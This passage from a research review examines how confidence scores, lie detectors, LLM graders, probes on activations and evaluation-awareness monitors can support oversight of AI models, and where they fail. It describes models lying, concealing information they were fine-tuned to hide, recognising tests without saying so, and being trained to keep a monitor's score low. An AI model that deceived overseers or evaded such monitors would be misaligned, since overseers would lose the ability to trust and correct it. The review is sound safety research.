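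In their interpretation, the models learn to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which is possible for any question. They also learn how well they tend to do on familiar topics, as an outside observer could from a record of their results. A probe in the middle of the network supports this distinction, since it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

Anyone who can read the option probabilities can calculate consistency without training anything. On unfamiliar topics, this training therefore mostly teaches a model to estimate what its token probabilities already show, and it leaves confident mistakes undetected. Yax and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may be impossible to detect from inside the network, because it can store a false belief as firmly as a true one.

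The trivia test by Meyer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this applies to every model. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. If stated confidence had been no better than chance at separating these four from right answers, its AUROC would have been at most about 0.78, even with the other five errors ranked perfectly. The actual AUROC was 0.956, so the four must have ranked below about 90% of the right answers on average. Three samples are a crude test of consistency, and four errors are very few, but the stated confidence seems to have carried information that repeated sampling did not show.

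## Whether confidence scores can serve oversight

People who supervise a model often need to know only which cases to check. A confidence score can help them if it tends to differ in the cases that matter, whatever the reason. This third view of the signal doesn't require settling whether the model has self-knowledge.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, make a similar distinction for lie detectors. Under what they call the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for auditing a model, and a moderate signal is enough, even if the detector responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope well out of reach and the weak hope plausible.

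Overseers still have one reason to care why a confidence score changes. They can test the score only on cases where they know the truth, but they rely on it in cases where they don't. If nobody knows why the score changes, nobody can predict whether it will change in the new cases too.

### Lie detection from unrelated questions

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used yes-or-no questions to detect lies, which they defined as false answers to questions that the model normally gets right. GPT-3.5 never answered yes when asked whether it had just lied, so they instead followed each suspected lie with 48 unrelated questions. Some were about lying, some were about facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A logistic regression then estimated the chance that the model had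 lied from a weighted sum of the answers. They trained it on GPT-3.5's lies and true answers and applied it unchanged to other kinds of lie and other models.

One version of the detector used only the words "yes" and "no", and another used the yes–no logit differences. The table shows some of the results.

| Kind of lie | Type of question | AUROC from the words | AUROC from the logit differences |
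|---|---|---|---|
| About one topic only | No right answer | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| To reach a goal in a role-play | No right answer | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| To reach a goal in a role-play | About lying | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | About lying | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | No right answer | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| By other models told to lie | No right answer | 0.78 | 0.75 |

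In the first row, the words were almost useless for telling lies from true answers, while the logit differences separated them nearly perfectly. The logit differences also did better in most of the other comparisons, but not in the last two rows.

The detector seems to respond to a model's general tendency to lie rather than to a particular false statement. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's right answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

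Cooney and colleagues retested the method with 50 unrelated questions, training a new detector for each model. The median AUROC was 0.93 on models instructed to lie, but fell to 0.62 on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to hide something. One of these 13 models used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French, as if the user were a woman, but when asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

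Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. A model that lies about only one subject may show little general readiness to lie, though this is hard to reconcile with the detector's score of 0.99 on lies about a single topic in the original study. Without a better account of why the method works, an overseer couldn't have predicted where it would fail.

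### Graders that use every score

Developers often use one model to grade the answers of another, and a single grade, like a bare "no", leaves out the probabilities behind it. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 5, and another answer a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason graders' scores contradict their direct comparisons between answers.

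Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average score with the most likely score on pairs of answers for which people had said which was better. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons because it could often identify the better answer when the most likely scores tied. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied in 35% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% for GPT-4o. In those pairs, the average favoured the better answer 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o.

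A tie counted as half right, so breaking these ties with the average should raise Llama's accuracy by about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points, and GPT-4o's by 3.7. The actual gains were 7.1 and 4.0 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from pairs with identical most likely scores. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually works better than taking one score.

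Grading is the best case for the third view. We can check a grader's slight preference for one answer against human preferences without deciding whether the grader knows it has that preference. An overseer looking for hidden goals or altered activations rarely has as many cases with known answers.

### Whether a model recognizes a test

Safety tests can mislead if models behave differently when they detect a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also detect one without mentioning it. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the AUROC in that study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

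Li and colleagues developed the method further. They ask a model up to five questions about each transcript and calculate

P(eval) = number of answers that indicate a test / number of questions.

Despite its name, this score is an average of discrete answers rather than a token probability, so five questions can give only six different values. It still separated tests from real use in 12 models, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89.

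P(eval) varies partly for reasons unrelated to testing. In one comparison, every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models. Among real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in P(eval), when it should have accounted for none. Li and colleagues found that this effect can change which models appear best at recognizing tests.

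*Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* describes a method that uses the model's probabilities to estimate how likely the model was to write that it might be in a test, whether or not it did. For Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3 32B, this worked better than searching the text for such sentences and needed 10 to 100 times fewer replies. It needs fewer for the same reason as in Vogel's "cat" example, where reading the probability once replaces sampling thousands of answers.

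### What an overseer needs from a score

If half of all trials contain an alteration, a model that always gives a 50% chance of one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an overseer identify the altered trials. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence in Ferrara's experiment was badly calibrated but carried some information, so an overseer should prefer it to a constant 50%. No correction can make a constant score informative, but with enough labelled trials, an overseer can correct poor calibration by measuring how often alterations occur at each level of stated confidence.

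Discrimination is enough for an overseer who can check 500 cases a day and picks the most suspicious ones. Calibration matters when the overseer has to decide about each case separately. For example, if a check costs $10 and a missed case costs $1,000, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real case is above 1%. A score that only ranks the cases doesn't show which ones are above that threshold.

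A calibrated score can also stop being calibrated when the overseer starts to use it, because the meaning of an alarm depends on how common real cases are. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

odds of a real case after an alarm = odds before the alarm × H / F.

An alarm from a monitor with a hit rate (H) of 13% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 5% multiplies the odds that a case is real by about 2.65. In an experiment where half the cases are real, an alarm therefore has a 73% chance of being correct. Where 1 case in 100 is real, that chance is 2.6%. The monitor discriminates equally well in both settings, but a displayed probability of 73% would be far too high in the second.

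Overseers also have to choose a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how good their choice is. Cooney and colleagues tested two linear probes, setting each threshold so that about 1% of ordinary replies would cause an alarm. On the models fine-tuned to hide something, both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, but median balanced accuracy over lies and honest answers was 0.52 for the first and 0.65 for the second. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold, so most of the first probe's poor result comes from its threshold.

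A mistake in setting the threshold can also make a detector look much better than it is. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

### The cost of a weak signal

Ferrara's result would give the monitor with a 13% hit rate if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, with a d′ of 0.53. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the average for unaltered cases. The average for altered cases is 0.53 standard deviations higher than that for unaltered cases, so the threshold is 1.115 standard deviations above it, and 13% of altered cases would score above the threshold.

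Suppose the overseer has 10,000 cases and 100 of them are real. The monitor raises an alarm for 13 of the real cases, misses the other 87, and raises 495 false alarms among the remaining 9,900 cases. Only 2.6% of its 508 alarms are true.

Checking 508 cases at random would find about 5 real ones, so the score makes the checks more productive. It could be worth using if it takes almost no effort to compute and the checks take little, or if a different test follows each alarm. It can't show that a model is safe, because most real cases cause no alarm.

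If 100 of 10,000 items were real cases, a monitor that caught all 100 with a 5% false-alarm rate would still be right in only 17% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the hit rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate. A monitor that caught half of the real cases would therefore need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which requires a d′ of about 2.6.

These figures depend heavily on the bell curves, which don't fit Qwen2.5-7B's confidence exactly. If the whole effect came from a large drop on 29% of the altered trials, an alarm set for very low confidence would catch those trials with hardly any false alarms. An overseer should therefore measure the hit rate directly at the false-alarm rate they can accept. This takes many unaltered cases, since at a 1% rate, 100 of them would produce only one false alarm on average.

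### Asking more than once

Averaging several readings can strengthen a weak signal. If the errors in n readings are independent, they partly cancel, and d′ grows with the square root of n. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the d′ of the average is

d′ₙ = d′ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The table shows what this means for a d′ of 0.53 and 5% false alarms.

| Readings averaged | Real cases caught if errors are independent | Real cases caught if ρ = 0.5 |
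|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 4 | 28% | 16% |
| 10 | 51% | 18% |
| 25 | 84% | 18% |

With ρ = 0.5, the share never rises above 19%, however many readings the overseer takes.

Some errors are independent, such as the chance variation between sampled answers. But many errors come from the case itself, and asking again repeats them. For example, an obscure question may make a model unsure every time, with or without an alteration. Repeating an identical question also adds no information if the software uses greedy decoding or the overseer reads the token probability.

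Asking different questions is more promising. Pacchiardi and colleagues reset the conversation after each of their 48 questions so that one answer couldn't influence the next. Resetting reduces the correlation between errors but can't remove it, because every question still follows the same conversation and goes to the same model.

### Access, reasoning and wording

Many overseers can't read token probabilities. This limit mainly affects customers and outside auditors, since developers can read everything their own models compute. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, for example, Kale (2026) could study GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only through the confidence they stated. Overseers who depend on stated confidence can still choose when to ask for it. On mathematics questions, the two models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61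 when Kale asked before they answered and 0.77 when Kale asked afterwards.

Written reasoning creates a different problem, because the probability of the verdict then depends on the argument the model happened to write. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. They also found that reasoning lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 79.3% to 72.7%.

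Reasoning can also help, though. Some small graders needed it to judge directly which of two answers was better. Overseers can also read the reasoning themselves. In Cooney and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned models, the best detector was another language model that read the written reasoning, with an average accuracy of 0.82 over lies and honest answers. The comparison favoured this detector because they had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. An overseer who wants both the reasoning and an informative probability can sample several lines of reasoning and average the verdicts, but this takes several times as much computation.

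The wording of the question can affect a model's answer as much as the case itself. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 indicated a test 0% to 5% of the time when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind a conversation, but more than 89% of the time when they asked about the origin of the same conversations. Needham and colleagues found that questions chosen for GPT-4.1 lowered the AUROC of some other models by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model.

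Other methods have the same weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a lie detector that reads a model's activations. Before applying it, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. This greatly improved the detector on one set of questions with Llama models but made it somewhat worse with Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found that the best range of scores for an AI grader depends on the grader and the dataset.

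A new wording that raises every score equally leaves the AUROC unchanged. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly for this reason, since a question that mentions tests may make a model more likely to classify any conversation as a test. The same rise can still push scores over a fixed threshold. If the wording affects ambiguous conversations more than clear ones, the AUROC changes too. An overseer therefore has to choose the wording and threshold for each model separately, using labelled cases, and then keep both fixed.

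### Training that changes the score

Even with fixed wording, the meaning of a confidence score can change when the developer trains the model further. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a right answer the model was sure of, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake. This training does not reward accurate confidence. On four sets of factual questions, the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence ranged from 0.18 to 0.66.

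Training can also reverse a signal, as preference training did with OLMo-3.1-32B's reports of injections. An overseer who had calibrated a monitor on the earlier version would have interpreted the later version's signal as meaning the opposite of what it did.

If a developer used the score as a reward or penalty, training could teach the model to keep the score low without changing the behaviour that the score was supposed to reveal. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to evade the detectors, and the detectors still got much worse. Their results may therefore overstate how well detectors would work on a model trained this way. One precaution is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only for checking.

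### Reading the activations

Ferrara recommends that overseers read activations instead of asking the model, arguing that the activations contain a signal that questions to the model have so far failed to reveal. The results support this for the alteration in that experiment. The better of Ferrara's two linear probes classified 46 of 48 cases correctly. If its two errors were one missed case and one false alarm, it would catch 96% of altered cases and raise false alarms on 4% of unaltered ones. If 1 case in 100 were altered, about 19% of its alarms would be correct, which is still low but seven times the share for stated confidence. The catch and false-alarm rates are rough, though, because there were only 48 test cases.

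Probes also do better than stated confidence on ordinary questions. In five open models, Kale compared the best linear probe with the confidence the models stated after answering. The probe's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was higher by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic.

Probes can pick up a difference between tests and ordinary use that a model's text doesn't show. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. In six open models, the probe separated test questions from ordinary chat requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. When the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that it had recognized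 the test.

The test questions and chat requests also differed in subject and style, so the probe may have partly responded to those differences. Heidari and colleagues also report that the probe's score hardly correlated with how openly a reply mentioned a test (below 0.19 in every model), but a low correlation was almost inevitable. In one model, only 0.17% of replies got a score above zero for mentioning a test. If each reply counts once, even a probe that ranked all those replies first would have a rank correlation of about 0.07.

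*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a stricter test. The researchers resampled each model's reasoning until they could find no mention of being tested. They trained probes on non-programming tasks and applied them to programming tasks, so the probes couldn't rely on subject matter. The probes still separated tests from real use in the models' replies, with an AUROC of 0.81 for a Nemotron model and 0.71 for a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

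Reading activations avoids the loss of information at the output, but a monitor that does this may still fail on new kinds of cases. In Cooney and colleagues' experiments, one probe's AUROC was 0.91 on models told to lie and 0.75 on models fine-tuned to hide something. The AUROC of a second probe, which read the activations while the model answered the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Both probes kept more of the signal than the yes–no logit differences did.

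Later training may be less of a problem for probes than for answers. Heidari and colleagues compared four stages in the training of two OLMo models. The direction that separated tests from real use changed considerably between the base model and the first chat version, but stayed almost the same through preference training and reasoning training (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical). This result covers one direction in one family of models, and nobody was training those models to hide it.

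### Training a model to state its signal

Only someone who can run the model's weights can use a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore trained models to state the confidence a probe would have estimated, so that anyone reading the text could use it. They first trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using activations from after the model finished reasoning and before it answered. The model then answered thousands of factual questions, 20 times each, and stated its confidence. In each reply, they replaced the stated number with the probe's estimate. A second language model removed replies in which the new number didn't fit the wording, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the remaining replies.

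In one of these replies, Qwen3-14B had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66, so the model learned to report lower confidence, although 66 is still high for a wrong answer.

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on replies in which they had replaced the original confidence numbers with a probe's estimates. On questions from sources not used in training, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Models trained on the same replies with the original numbers remained almost as badly calibrated as before, so the improvement came from the probe's estimates.

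The probe is good at identifying which questions the model can answer, but much weaker at separating right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC 0.65 for Qwen3-14B). A model that learns from the probe can't be expected to do better. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its percentages were no longer accurate.

Kale uses a related method to save time, though the overseer still needs access to the model's activations. One probe uses the activations after an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. A second probe learns to predict that estimate from the activations before the model starts to answer. The second probe recovers much of the improvement in calibration that comes from waiting for the answer, so a system could decide early to look something up or pass the question to a person.

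A trained statement is part of the model's text, so a prompt or further training can change it while the underlying activations stay the same. For an overseer, this is a weakness that a probe doesn't share. The statement may also cover only what the training covered. Xi and colleagues trained models to state how likely an answer was to be right, not whether someone had altered their activations. Rivera and Africa did train models to report injections, but one of their models missed most vectors that were very different from those in its training.
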